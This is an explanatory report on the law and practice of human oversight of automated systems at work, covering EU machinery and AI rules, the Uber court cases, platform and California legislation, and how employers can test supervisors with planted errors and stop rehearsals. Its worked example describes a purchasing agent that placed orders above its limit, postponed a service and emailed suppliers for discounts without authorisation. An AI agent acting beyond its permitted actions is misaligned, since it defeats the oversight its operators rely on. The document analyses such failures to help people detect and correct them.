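The 2018 Uber crash in Arizona shows what can happen when a vehicle's safety depends on a supervisor's attention. The safety driver was supposed to step in if the software failed, but was looking down when it did. The Machinery Regulation would rule out relying on a supervisor in this way for an autonomous pallet truck, though it would not have applied to a car on a public road in the United States.

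One crash can't show how often autonomous machines at work depart from their planned operation. EU member states had to send the Commission data on machinery accidents, including serious close calls they knew of, by 20 July 2025. Nine had still not done so by November, according to *Key takeaways from the November 2025 MEG meeting*, a report by CECE, the construction equipment makers' association. CECE's *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)* reports that by April 2026 the Commission's study had finished collecting and comparing data but was still turning the legal risk criteria into measurable indicators.

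The Commission wants this data to decide which kinds of machine need stricter assessment before sale. But even complete figures might not reveal an autonomy gap. A record that a truck crushed someone's foot doesn't show whether the truck had left its permitted route or the factory had painted the pedestrian walkway in the wrong place. To determine that, an investigator would need the truck's records and the factory's map.

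### What the Omnibus changed for machinery

The AI Act originally applied its high-risk requirements directly to some AI in machinery. In the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, the European Union moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I, which lists EU product laws. The high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A, such as lifts. Very little of the Act applies to products in Section B, so the requirements have to come through the product's own law.

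The Commission must now add requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under powers given to it by Parliament and the Council. These acts must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight under Article 14, and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. According to the text reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, Parliament or the Council can block an act by objecting within two months, and either can extend that period by another two months.

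The Commission does not have to carry over Article 26, which sets out the employer's duties. The factory would therefore have no duty under the AI Act to assign a competent and trained person to a truck with high-risk AI, to monitor the truck or to inform workers before using it. It has similar duties under occupational safety law, but they are less specific about AI. If the software that runs the trucks also scored the warehouse staff or assigned them tasks based on their behaviour, that use would probably still be high-risk under the Act's employment rules, and Article 26 would apply to it.

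Few machines are likely to be affected at first. As with other products, AI in a machine is high-risk only if people's safety depends on it and the machine is a type that requires outside assessment. According to the Northern Ireland Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), which includes a UK government memorandum, the second condition also covers machines whose makers can avoid outside assessment by following harmonised standards. The UK government thinks relatively few machines meet both conditions today. A truck that stops for people probably meets them if it relies on a trained vision system to recognise people, but probably not if it uses a conventional laser scanner.

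### Industry's case and the trade unions' objection

Manufacturers wanted to avoid having the same AI assessed twice. In *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace risks in Europe, gives the example of a company that makes both a machine and its AI safety component. The company might have had to assess the component under the AI Act, then again as part of the whole machine under the Machinery Regulation. At the expert group's April 2025 meeting, Ireland asked whether a manufacturer would need two different assessment bodies, and the European Commission had no definitive answer. Businesses that met the UK government in Belfast were also mainly concerned about the complexity of complying with several sets of rules.

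The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) objects that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication. The text partly supports this. For products that remain in Section A, the ordinary product assessment has to include the AI requirements, so the Act does not require a second complete procedure. But the combined procedure still needs an assessment body qualified in both fields, and manufacturers could not be sure of finding one. The manufacturers therefore have a stronger complaint about uncertainty than about double work.

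*Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, a European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) article published in Social Europe in August 2026, describes a hypothetical forklift whose AI should brake before a collision. A colleague steps out from behind some boxes, the system fails to recognise him, and the driver has to brake at the last moment. There is no record to show the driver or a safety representative why the system failed. ETUC fears that the new rules will be weaker than the old ones and that workers will wait two years for them.

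The waiting time is a weaker objection than it seems, because the AI Act's requirements for AI in regulated products don't apply until 2 August 2028, and machinery would have had to wait as long in Section A. But if the Commission missed its deadline, lifts would come under the AI requirements on time and forklifts would not.

ETUC's point about content is stronger, because nobody yet knows what the requirements for machinery will be. ETUC writes in its article that the Commission "has launched a proposal", but this may refer only to the task the Omnibus gives the Commission. The Commission does not seem to have published a draft delegated act by December 2026.

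ETUC also worries that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exclude the forklift's brake. The current text should cover the brake, because its purpose is to prevent injury and its failure would endanger people. The exclusion for convenience and efficiency would apply to software that only plans the shortest route. ETUC is also concerned about systems that serve both safety and efficiency. The maker of a route planner that also keeps trucks away from crowded aisles might describe it as an efficiency tool, although people would be relying on it for their safety.

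### What protects workers until 2028

The Machinery Regulation's own requirements, including the rules on supervision, detection and learning machines, apply from January 2027. ETUC's article is right that they contain no equivalent of the AI Act's rules on data governance, bias and quality management. A truck's vision system trained mostly on pictures of people standing upright might fail to recognise someone crouching. Section 1.2.1 does not mention training data, but the truck must still be able to detect that person, so a manufacturer that relied on that system alone would have broken section 3.3.3.

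Some machines also need outside assessment before sale. ETUC points out that the Machinery Regulation's list of these machines includes those that use AI for a safety function. ETUC opposed an earlier industry request to postpone the assessments.

Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can show that high-risk AI in a machine meets the requirements by using the harmonised standards for the AI Act, once these exist. At the April 2025 meeting, the representative of the European standards bodies did not know of any machinery committee working specifically on AI, possibly because few machines seemed to use AI for safety.

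The delegated acts will change the requirements for new machines, so trucks that the factory buys in 2027 could stay in use for years without meeting the new ones. The factory can ask the manufacturer how it tested whether the trucks detect people who are crouching, carrying boxes or wearing dark clothes. It can also repeat some of these tests in its own aisles with a dummy.

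## Human review of automated decisions about workers

When software disciplines workers, dismisses them or assigns their work, the law relies on a person to review the decision. No sensor can detect an unfair dismissal the way a pallet truck detects someone in its path. Courts and legislators have had to define what the reviewer must do, since an employer could otherwise have someone sign off on decisions without reviewing them.

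### Decisions made solely by a computer

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. An employer can still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if the law authorises it or if the person has explicitly consented. When the employer relies on contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

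Under guidelines from European data protection authorities, a decision can still count as "solely" automated even if an employer has someone sign it. Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch legal commentary, that human involvement may not be merely symbolic and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

A system can also make the decision before the person with formal authority does. Baum and Laux cite the *SCHUFA* case, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. By the same reasoning, the ranking that leaves 280 applications unopened might count as the decision to reject those applicants, even if the recruiter signs every rejection letter. Article 22 already applies to her employer, but the AI Act's duties for hiring systems won't apply for more than a year.

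### What Uber said its staff did

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in three cases brought by drivers against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. One concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had permanently deactivated for alleged fraud.

According to *Uber judgment*, a commentary by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber argued that people had made these decisions. Its software used dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, and two members of a risk team then decided what to do. Internal protocols required them to consider other facts besides the software's information. WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary of the case adds that the team worked in Kraków and, according to Uber, investigated each case manually.

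De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* reports that the two employees had to agree before Uber deactivated an account, and that the lower court had accepted this as meaningful human intervention.

The appeal court wanted evidence that the employees had influenced the outcome. For three of the four drivers, Uber could not explain how the employees had done so, and the court saw no sign that anyone had contacted the drivers or let them give their side. Uber also gave no examples or figures for cases in which the team had contacted a driver after a temporary block and based its decision on the conversation. The court concluded that Uber had not shown that the reviews were much more than a symbolic act.

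The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before deactivating his account. Uber's statement about the interview was undisputed, and the court found it sufficiently plausible that a person had really intervened.

### What evidence would have been enough

The difference between the four drivers suggests what Uber could have shown, though the court did not list specific requirements. A dated note of what the reviewers examined besides the fraud signal, a record of the driver's answer, and figures on how often the team cleared a suspect would have helped. If the software had flagged 500 drivers and the team had cleared 60 of them after speaking to them, Uber could have argued that its staff influenced the decisions.

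If the team had cleared nobody, the figure would be harder to interpret, because the software might have been right every time or the reviewers might have approved whatever it suggested. Notes in the individual files could help a court determine which had happened.

Even an interview is imperfect evidence, because a manager can hold one after making up her mind. Article 22 also concerns whether a person took part in the decision, not whether the decision was right, so the fourth driver could have been innocent and still have lost this part of his case.

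### The right to an explanation

The other cases were mainly about access to information. According to WageIndicator's April 2023 summary of the Ola case, drivers had asked about their fraud probability scores, their earning profiles and how Ola allocated journeys. The court ordered Ola to give them enough information to understand the reasons for a decision or to challenge it. Metikoš reports that companies must disclose which factors they considered and, in aggregate, how much weight each had. They can't withhold everything by claiming trade secrets.

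The rulings cover more than dismissal. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) lists assigning rides, calculating prices and rating drivers among the processes that the court treated as automated decisions. The same rule could apply to a shift agent that publishes rosters by itself, if the rosters significantly affect the mechanics' income or rest.

The court also ruled that this right to an explanation applies only to decisions made without meaningful human involvement. An employer that adds meaningful human review may therefore owe its workers less information about the algorithm, even if the algorithm still largely determines the outcome. Metikoš criticises this and prefers the approach of the Austrian data protection authority, which in 2020 granted an explanation of a decision that was not fully automated.

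The AI Act has since filled part of this gap. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, note that Article 86 gives people subject to high-risk systems a right to a meaningful explanation from the deployer. They also warn that an employer may struggle to oversee a hiring system whose provider built it on another company's model, because that provider may lack the necessary technical information. A reviewer could then have full authority to reject a score but no way to find out how the system produced it.

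### Penalties against Uber

The drivers won but did not immediately get their information. According to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), a court imposed a penalty of 584,000 euros on Uber in October 2023 for failing to comply.

The Dutch data protection authority has since fined Uber nearly 825 million euros in a separate case. Uber had temporarily deactivated accounts over suspected fraud with no human intervention, according to *Automated decisions*, an announcement by CNIL, the French regulator, which cooperated in the investigation. The Dutch authority found that Uber had also deactivated accounts over low customer ratings, both temporarily and permanently, with no human intervention.

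Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands data protection authority fines Uber EUR825m over automated suspensions and deactivations* reports that Uber said suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivation. But the regulator's finding also covered temporary blocks. An employer that has people review only the final decision may already have broken Article 22 when its software suspends someone without pay.

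### The Platform Work Directive

Directive (EU) 2024/2831, the Platform Work Directive, sets more detailed rules for digital labour platforms, such as apps that arrange taxi rides or food deliveries. Its main rules on algorithms protect self-employed people as well as employees. The directive doesn't cover the factory's shift agent, because the factory isn't a platform.

Article 10 requires platforms to oversee their automated systems. At least every two years, and with workers' representatives involved, a platform must evaluate how individual decisions affect people, including their working conditions and equal treatment. If it finds a high risk of discrimination or that decisions have infringed people's rights, it must take the necessary steps, which may include changing the system or ending its use.

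The platform also needs enough staff for this work, and they must have the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions. The directive protects them from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for overriding decisions. This addresses a weakness in many review arrangements, where a supervisor who rejects one suspension in five may look slow or disloyal to a manager who bought the software to save time.

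Under the directive, only a human being may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate a person's account or contract, or take any other equally harmful decision. Unlike Article 22, this rule has no exception for consent or contractual necessity. The directive doesn't specify how much thought a person must give a case before their click counts as a human decision, so courts may well draw on the Amsterdam rulings.

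Article 11 adds a review after the decision. The person can ask for an explanation and speak to a contact person at the platform. For the most serious decisions, such as suspending an account or refusing payment, the platform must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. If the person requests a review, the platform has two weeks to reply in writing. If a decision infringed the person's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is no longer possible, pay compensation.

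Suppose a delivery app's software suspects a courier of faking deliveries because his phone repeatedly lost its signal in one neighbourhood. Under the directive, a person has to decide whether to suspend him. If she wrongly suspends him, he can point out the signal problem in his request for review. If the same thing happens to couriers across that neighbourhood, the regular evaluation should find the problem even if none of them complains.

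### Transposition and the Quality Jobs Act

EU member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* (Szabová, 2026) reported that progress had been slow in August. The Czech government had published a draft but expected its key provisions to apply only from 1 January 2027, a month late.

Germany was further behind. Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) reports that the government had published no draft by 28 September. On 25 September the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, had asked the government to present a bill. CMS's *From gig to guarantee*, written before the deadline, found that Hungary had taken no steps to transpose the directive. Arthur Cox's *A Practical Roadmap For Employer Compliance With The EU Platform Work Directive*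 (2026) notes that work on legislation had begun in Ireland by March.

The delay matters because a directive generally doesn't bind a private company until national law implements it. A courier in a state that missed the deadline usually can't sue a platform under the directive, although national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as possible. The courier still has rights under the GDPR, which applies directly.

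Workers outside platforms might gain similar rights through the Quality Jobs Act, which the European Commission scheduled for the last quarter of 2026. The Commission consulted unions and employers' organisations on the act, including on the use of algorithms to manage workers. The plan creates no duties for employers yet, because Parliament and the Council must agree on any proposal the Commission publishes.

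### California's SB 947

Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed a narrower rule, SB 947 (the No Robo Bosses Act), on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The act's official text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), covers computer systems whose scores, classifications or recommendations assist or replace human judgement and materially affect people.

The law bars an employer from relying solely on such a system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer relies primarily on the system's output, it must have a person corroborate the decision, and it must notify the employee. The law does not define "primarily", so employers and employees will probably argue about cases in which a manager considered a software score alongside her own impression.

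An article for employers in the National Law Review overstates the notice requirement. It says employees must receive notice when a system "played a role" in the decision, but the measure itself requires notice only when the employer primarily relied on the system. A manager who gave the system's score some weight may therefore not have to mention the system.

The reviewer can corroborate a decision with the data behind the system's output or other relevant information, such as personnel files, evaluations, the employee's work or witness interviews. If she can't corroborate the output, or concludes it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

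A weak point in the law is that it doesn't require a reviewer to look beyond the data the software used. Suppose the software recommends dismissing a mechanic because he completed no repairs for six months. A reviewer who checks only the repair records will find no repairs and may consider the output corroborated. If she also opens his personnel file, she'll see that he was on parental leave, and the law would then prevent the employer from using the misleading output.

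The employer must give the employee a separate notice in plain language when it announces the decision. The notice must say that the employer relied primarily on an automated system and that a person reviewed and corroborated the output. It must also name a contact and mention the ban on retaliation. The employee can then ask for a meaningful description of their own data that the system used. According to CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), an earlier version of the bill would have given the employee a copy of the most recent 12 months of that data.

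### Who is left out, and who can sue

SB 947 requires no human review when software rejects an applicant or assigns a shift. It does ban some uses outright, such as inferring an employee's protected status or breaking safety law, so a dangerous shift schedule could still violate SB 947.

The duties to review and notify in the final text of the bill protect only employees. An article in the National Law Review describes a specific exclusion for gig workers, but no clause mentions them. Earlier versions protected "workers" and covered "deactivation", the word platforms use for closing an account. Amendments replaced "workers" and removed "deactivation" from most of the bill. A driver who works as an independent contractor therefore has no right to the review that Uber's drivers fought for in Amsterdam, unless he can show that he is an employee.

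The rule on proof still includes the word "deactivation." Once someone shows that an employer used a system for a disciplinary or deactivation decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This helps employees, who rarely know how their manager reached a decision. It also gives employers a reason to keep the kind of records that Uber lacked.

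Enforcement is weaker. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can bring cases, but according to the article on enforcement, employees can't sue for lost wages or emotional distress. An earlier version of the bill would have allowed workers to claim damages. Employees can still use California's Private Attorneys General Act to seek civil penalties on the state's behalf.

The civil penalty is 500 dollars per violation. If an employer dismissed 40 people on an unchecked score without notifying them, and the missing review and missing notice counted as separate violations for each person, the penalty would be 40,000 dollars. That could be less than the salary of one manager employed for a year to review such decisions properly. Courts can also award punitive damages and legal fees. The Labor Commissioner can order temporary relief during an investigation, which may matter more to someone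 about to lose a job.

Unions can waive the law in a collective agreement, provided the waiver is explicit and the agreement protects workers from algorithmic management. The law also exempts systems that an employer reasonably needs to comply with certain federal rules or contracts for aircraft or defence.

| Law | Decisions that need human involvement | What the person must do | Who has this protection |
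|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Any with legal or similarly significant effects, subject to exceptions | Take a meaningful part, with power to change the result | Anyone, including applicants and contractors |
| Platform Work Directive | Restricting, suspending or ending an account or contract, and others as harmful | Make the decision, and review it on request | People who work through platforms |
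| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26, from December 2027 | None in particular, but someone must oversee the high-risk system | Monitor the system and be able to override or stop it | Applicants and workers affected by the system |
| SB 947, from July 2027 | Discipline and dismissal | Corroborate the output if the employer primarily relied on it | Employees in California |

### Signing every decision or watching the system

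Baum and Laux argue that someone who watches a system and can intervene, as Article 14 of the AI Act requires, may protect people better than someone who must take part in every decision. The wording of Article 22 of the GDPR suggests the second kind of oversight, but clicking "approve" without thinking would satisfy it.

This compares someone who monitors the system well with someone who approves its decisions carelessly. The Amsterdam court has already narrowed that difference by refusing to accept symbolic human review under Article 22 of the GDPR, and people can also monitor carelessly. It is fairer to ask which role makes better use of the same person's time.

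Suppose a warehouse's software recommends 100 written warnings a month, ten of them unfair, and a manager has five hours to check them. If she must sign each one, she has three minutes per warning and might stop two of the unfair ones. If she instead monitors the warnings without having to sign each one, she can examine 20 for 15 minutes each and might recognise four in five of the unfair ones among them. A random 20 would include two unfair warnings on average, so she would stop an average of 1.6, slightly fewer than by signing.

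The result changes if workers can object before a warning takes effect. If their objections led the reviewer to a set of 20 warnings that included six of the unfair ones, she would stop 4.8 of those six on average. These rates are invented, but they illustrate that a reviewer needs something to direct her attention. Workers are well placed to do this because they know about circumstances such as parental leave or a lost phone signal. SB 947's notice comes too late for this because employees receive it with the decision.

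Human oversight did not prevent discrimination in an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. With the fair system, their choices were less biased by gender, though their own prejudices still had an effect. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

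The professionals could reject any recommendation, which is also the main power Article 14 gives a human overseer. The experiment therefore offers little evidence that either role works when a person sees one case at a time. Correcting the system reduced bias more than having a person check its recommendations.

Discrimination is hard to see in a single case. Someone who compares several months of decisions could notice that a system rejects women twice as often as men, and could have it changed. This is the strongest reason to have a person monitor decisions over time, though the change would come too late for the applicants already rejected.

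A manager who reviews a system's decisions about her staff needs a way of judging their work that doesn't come from the system. Baum and Laux describe how people who use a predictive system for long enough can start to think about risk in the system's terms, even when they override it. A manager who has known her staff mainly through a productivity score may have trouble recognising a good mechanic whose score is too low. Reading some personnel files before she sees the scores might help.

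One clear advantage of requiring a manager to sign off on dismissals is that a dismissal waits if the manager is away. The employer pays some extra wages during the wait, but a mistaken dismissal can take away the worker's livelihood, so it makes sense to require a person's decision every time. A warehouse usually dismisses few enough workers for someone to talk to each one first. But it may make thousands of small roster changes, and a manager will probably achieve more by looking into complaints and checking who keeps getting the night shifts than by signing every change.

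## How employers can test whether supervision works

An employer can test supervision much as it tests a fire alarm, by staging a harmless version of the emergency and watching what happens. For the factory's purchasing agent, the head of maintenance could follow five steps:

1. List each type of action, its limit and the person who may approve more.
2. Compare that list with the agent's logs and live permissions.
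3. Plant known errors among the real requests and count how many the planner catches.
4. Rehearse stopping the agent, and time it.
5. Narrow the agent's autonomy if the results are poor, and repeat the tests after each change of model, task or staff.

An employer should decide what counts as a poor result before seeing any results, because it is hard to set a fair threshold once everyone knows who would fail it.

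### Step 1: list the actions and their limits

The three original rules left unclear whether the agent could place two 400-euro orders with one supplier on the same morning, so the head of maintenance now decides that the 500-euro limit applies per supplier per day. She also adds an action the rules didn't cover, ordering from a new supplier. The first three columns of the table are her list, and the last two come from step 2.

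| Action | What the agent may do alone | Who may approve more | What the settings allow | Last month's log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft an order | Anything | No approval needed | Anything | 210 drafts |
| Place an order | Up to 500 euros per supplier per day | The planner | Up to 5,000 euros per order | 140 orders without approval, six of them above 500 euros |
| Order from a new supplier | Nothing | The head of maintenance | Any supplier | None |
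| Change a service date | Nothing | Nobody, because the agent may only suggest dates | Any date | One press postponed |
| Ask suppliers for discounts | Not on the list | Nobody has decided | Any email | 11 emails |

### Step 2: compare the list with settings and logs

The head of maintenance counts seven actions the agent took without the required approval (the six large orders and the postponed service), one permission it never used (ordering from new suppliers), and one task it took on that nobody authorised (negotiating prices by email).

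The IT administrator can prevent more unapproved actions by lowering the account's ceiling and removing the agent's access to the calendar. The unused calendar access has done no harm yet, but she should remove it unless someone can explain why the agent needs it. Someone also needs to decide whether the agent should send emails asking for discounts. This may be a good idea, and if so, it should be added to the list of approved actions with a limit.

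The administrator should read the permissions from the live system on the day of the check, because software suppliers change defaults and colleagues add standing rules, so the installation notes may be out of date. Someone should also compare the log with a record the agent doesn't write, such as suppliers' invoices. If the invoices show 143 orders and the log shows only 140, the log is incomplete, and other counts taken from it may also be too low.

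These checks cover the agent and its settings, but not the planner. Suppose the administrator has lowered the ceiling so that every order above 500 euros needs the planner's approval. That closes one gap, but the factory now depends on the planner noticing when an order is wrong.

### Why approval rates prove nothing

The planner's approval rate is the easiest figure to get. Suppose she receives 100 requests in a month and five are wrong. A planner who rejects only those five would have the same 95% approval rate as one who rejects five correct requests and approves all the wrong ones.

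| | Careful planner | Careless planner |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong orders stopped | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Good orders stopped | 0 of 95 | 5 of 95 |
| Approval rate | 95% | 95% |

A real case has the same ambiguity. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a report from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), cites an audit of Viogén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. Police officers followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. EDPS comments that this may reflect trust in the tool but raises doubts about whether the officers judged for themselves. The 95 per cent figure alone can't show whether they did, because it doesn't reveal how many of the recommendations were wrong.

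Override rates have the same weakness as approval rates, since each can be calculated from the other. Setting a target for override rates would make matters worse, because a planner could meet a 5 per cent target by refusing every twentieth order without reading it. In *Human review*, the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, advises organisations to log each override and the reviewer's reasons. Someone can then check whether the reasons make sense, but a log of overrides can't contain the errors that the reviewer missed.

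### Step 3: plant known errors

To find out what the planner misses, the factory has to know which requests are wrong before she sees them, so it needs to plant wrong requests, in a test like the one Anthropic ran on 1,053 testers. The ICO lists a similar option, "mystery shopping", which gives reviewers deliberately misleading information to check that their input is meaningful.

A colleague who doesn't supervise the agent could prepare 30 false requests for the planner, ideally based on mistakes the agent has made or nearly made. One request might order seals that are already on the shelf, another might order ten pumps where the maintenance record calls for one, and a third might be for a machine the factory scrapped last year. The software marks each false request in a way the planner can't see and discards it if the planner approves it, so that no supplier receives it. The colleague should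 try this out on a few requests first, because a failure could send a real order to a supplier.

Test requests should appear at random times, including late in the shift, because Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands after seeing many prompts. After each test request, the planner learns whether she caught it.

The factory also has to count the good orders the planner stops, because otherwise a planner who refused everything would get a perfect score. A second person reviews her refusals and decides which orders were acceptable.

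The same method works for decisions about people. In the hiring case, the employer could add an invented applicant who has excellent qualifications but whom the software ranks 250th. The recruiter who opens only the top 20 files would miss this applicant however carefully she read them, so the fault would lie in the arrangement rather than her attention.

### How many errors to plant

A planner who catches all three planted errors has proved very little, because someone who catches only half of all errors would still catch all three one time in eight.

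The factory can use the same reasoning to work out how many cases it needs. Suppose it wants to claim that she catches at least 80 per cent of errors. If her true rate were exactly 80 per cent, she would have a 4.4 per cent chance (0.8¹⁴) of catching all 14 errors. That is below 5 per cent, so a perfect score on 14 supports the claim with 95 per cent confidence. With 13 errors, the chance would be 5.5 per cent, which is too high.

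| Claimed detection rate | Cases needed with no misses | Cases needed with one miss | Weeks for the no-miss test at two cases a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 80% | 14 | 22 | 7 |
| At least 90% | 29 | 46 | 15 |
| At least 95% | 59 | 93 | 30 |

The factory has to choose the column in advance. If it planned 14 cases, saw one miss and then added eight more to try to pass, the calculation would no longer be valid.

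The no-miss tests are harder to pass than they look. A planner who catches 90 per cent of errors has only a 23 per cent chance of catching all 14. If she misses one, the factory has failed to show that she catches more than 80 per cent, but it can't conclude that she catches fewer.

A larger test that allows for misses gives a fairer estimate of the planner's detection rate. Suppose she catches 24 of the 30 planted errors. Her measured rate is 80 per cent, but the 95 per cent Wilson interval, a standard way to express the uncertainty of a proportion, runs from about 63 to 90 per cent. The factory can reasonably claim that she catches more than half of such errors, but not that she catches at least 80 per cent.

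The calculations also assume that each case is an independent draw from the kind of error the factory cares about. If ten of the 30 requests have wrong quantities, those ten are too few to show much about how well she catches that type of error. A factory that worries most about one dangerous type of error should plant more of that type.

### Telling good orders from bad ones

Employers need to read the detection rate and the false-alarm rate together, because a supervisor can improve the first by becoming stricter or the second by becoming more lenient. Researchers in many fields use signal detection theory to separate strictness from skill. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs from AI.

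The usual index of skill is d′, pronounced "d prime":

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(5%) is −1.64. Someone who refuses good and bad orders equally often has a d′ of 0, and a higher d′ means she tells them apart better.

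Suppose three people each review the 30 planted errors and 300 good orders.

| | Planted errors stopped | Good orders stopped | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day planner | 24 (80%) | 15 (5%) | 0.84 + 1.64 ≈ 2.5 |
| Night planner | 27 (90%) | 120 (40%) | 1.28 + 0.25 ≈ 1.5 |
| Clerk who refuses every tenth order | 3 (10%) | 30 (10%) | −1.28 + 1.28 = 0 |

The night planner catches more errors than the day planner, mainly because she refuses so many orders. Her d′, which measures how well she distinguishes good orders from bad ones, is lower, and colleagues who need parts will probably start looking for ways around her. Still, the factory might prefer her for orders that could damage a press, where a missed error does far more harm than a delay. The employer has to decide how strict she should be, since d′ doesn't measure that.

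The index also helps explain why the planner's detection rate has fallen. If her d′ is unchanged, she has become more willing to approve orders, and planting errors more often might make her stricter again. If her d′ has fallen too, she has become worse at telling good orders from bad ones, perhaps because she is tired or because the requests no longer include what she needs to know.

With only 30 planted errors, d′ is a rough estimate. The uncertainty in the day planner's detection rate alone means her true d′ could be from about 2 to 3. The formula also doesn't work for a perfect score, because z(100%) is infinite. The usual fix is to add half a case to the number stopped and one case to the total, so 30 out of 30 becomes 30.5 out of 31.

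### False threats in airport baggage

Airports have used seeded tests for years. Screeners who check X-ray images of bags almost never see a real bomb, so many airports use threat image projection, in which software inserts a recorded image of a weapon into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The screener soon learns whether she caught it. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that many EU airports require screeners below a minimum detection rate to take extra training and pass a test before they return to work.

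Screeners at the European airport in the study caught 88 per cent of the false threats on average, compared with 13.6 per cent in Anthropic's experiment. The tasks are very different, but screeners look for threats all day, know that some will appear and get feedback each time.

The same study supports the objection that planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones. Its 51 professional screeners rated a sample of 600 of these images. After an adjustment for how the researchers chose the sample, 34 per cent of the images contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying openly on a small purse. Screeners in earlier research said they recognised some images as artificial, so they might learn to look for signs of a fake instead of signs of a weapon.

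When the software inserted the threat among loose items in a tray, 65 per cent of the images had a flaw or an unrealistic scene, compared with 8 per cent when it inserted the threat into a bag. A factory can look for similar patterns in its planted orders. If every planted order came from a supplier the planner had never heard of, she would soon learn to refuse unfamiliar names. Another employee who doesn't know which orders are planted could try to pick them out beforehand, and if that's easy, the colleague who writes them should make them harder to spot. The airport's records also show how often screeners missed each threat image over a year, and the factory could keep the same record to see which planted errors are hard to catch.

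### When supervisors know about the tests

People probably pay more attention when they know they may be tested. Planting errors also makes them more common, and Riz à Porta and colleagues note that screeners become more inclined to judge a bag safe when threats are rare. If three of the planner's 300 monthly requests are already wrong and the factory adds 30 more errors, she sees eleven times as many as usual. Her score that month could be well above her normal performance.

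Spreading the errors out helps, because 30 planted errors at two a week take 15 weeks and change her working day very little. Airports solve the problem more simply by never stopping the test. If planted errors are a permanent part of the job, the extra attention they cause is permanent too, so the test measures how she performs under her real working conditions. EDPS recommends threat image projection to keep supervisors alert when real errors are rare.

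Knowing about the test, seeing more errors and getting easy ones would all tend to raise the planner's score, so a bad result is more informative than a good one. If she misses half of the planted errors under these conditions, she will probably miss at least half of the real ones. Catching nearly all of them would show that she can recognise the mistakes the factory's staff thought of, but the agent may still make one that nobody imagined.

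### When testing becomes surveillance

A detection rate also measures an employee's performance, and workers have good reason to worry that a manager could use it to discipline or dismiss them. The factory could report results by shift instead of by name, but with only one planner on each shift, everyone would know whose result it was.

A more reliable protection is a written agreement to use the results to change the system and not to punish the planner. The factory can negotiate this with workers' representatives when it carries out its duty to consult workers about safety. The planner should know that tests take place and what the factory records, but not when the next false order will arrive. The factory can count 30 answers without filming her screen or recording her eye movements. If an AI system chose the errors and scored her, it might itself be a high-risk system for evaluating workers.

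Such an agreement also makes the results more reliable, because a planner who could lose her job over a missed error would have good reason to refuse anything doubtful, which would raise the false-alarm rate. The EDPS argues that when a supervisor misses an alert, an organisation should ask why the system produced more alerts than she could manage, not only why she failed to act. If both planners miss the same false order, the request probably doesn't show the information they need.

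This protection has a drawback. The public may reasonably expect an airport screener who repeatedly misses weapons to stop screening bags until she improves. The same could be true of someone who approves changes to safety-critical machines. In either case, the employer could move the worker to other tasks without treating the result as misconduct.

### Step 4: rehearse the stop

A stop button that works can still be useless if nobody presses it in time. The factory should therefore measure the time from the first sign of trouble until the agent reaches a safe state.

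Suppose the IT administrator sets up a rehearsal with test suppliers, so that no real company receives an order. She makes the agent simulate a fault by ordering the same seals from a different supplier every three minutes, for up to 500 euros each time.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 9:00 | The agent places the first unneeded order |
| 9:14 | The planner notices several orders for the same seals |
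| 9:20 | She reaches the administrator, because she can't stop the agent herself |
| 9:24 | The administrator suspends the agent |
| 9:31 | The administrator has cancelled the waiting orders and checked that no other agent is still working on them |

The agent reached a safe state after 31 minutes. By the time the administrator suspended it, it had placed eight orders, worth up to 4,000 euros, all within its limit. Noticing the problem took 14 minutes and finding the right person took six, but pressing the button took only a second, so a faster button would not help. If the software alerted the planner to the second order for the same seals and she could suspend the agent herself, she might stop it by 9:05, after two orders.

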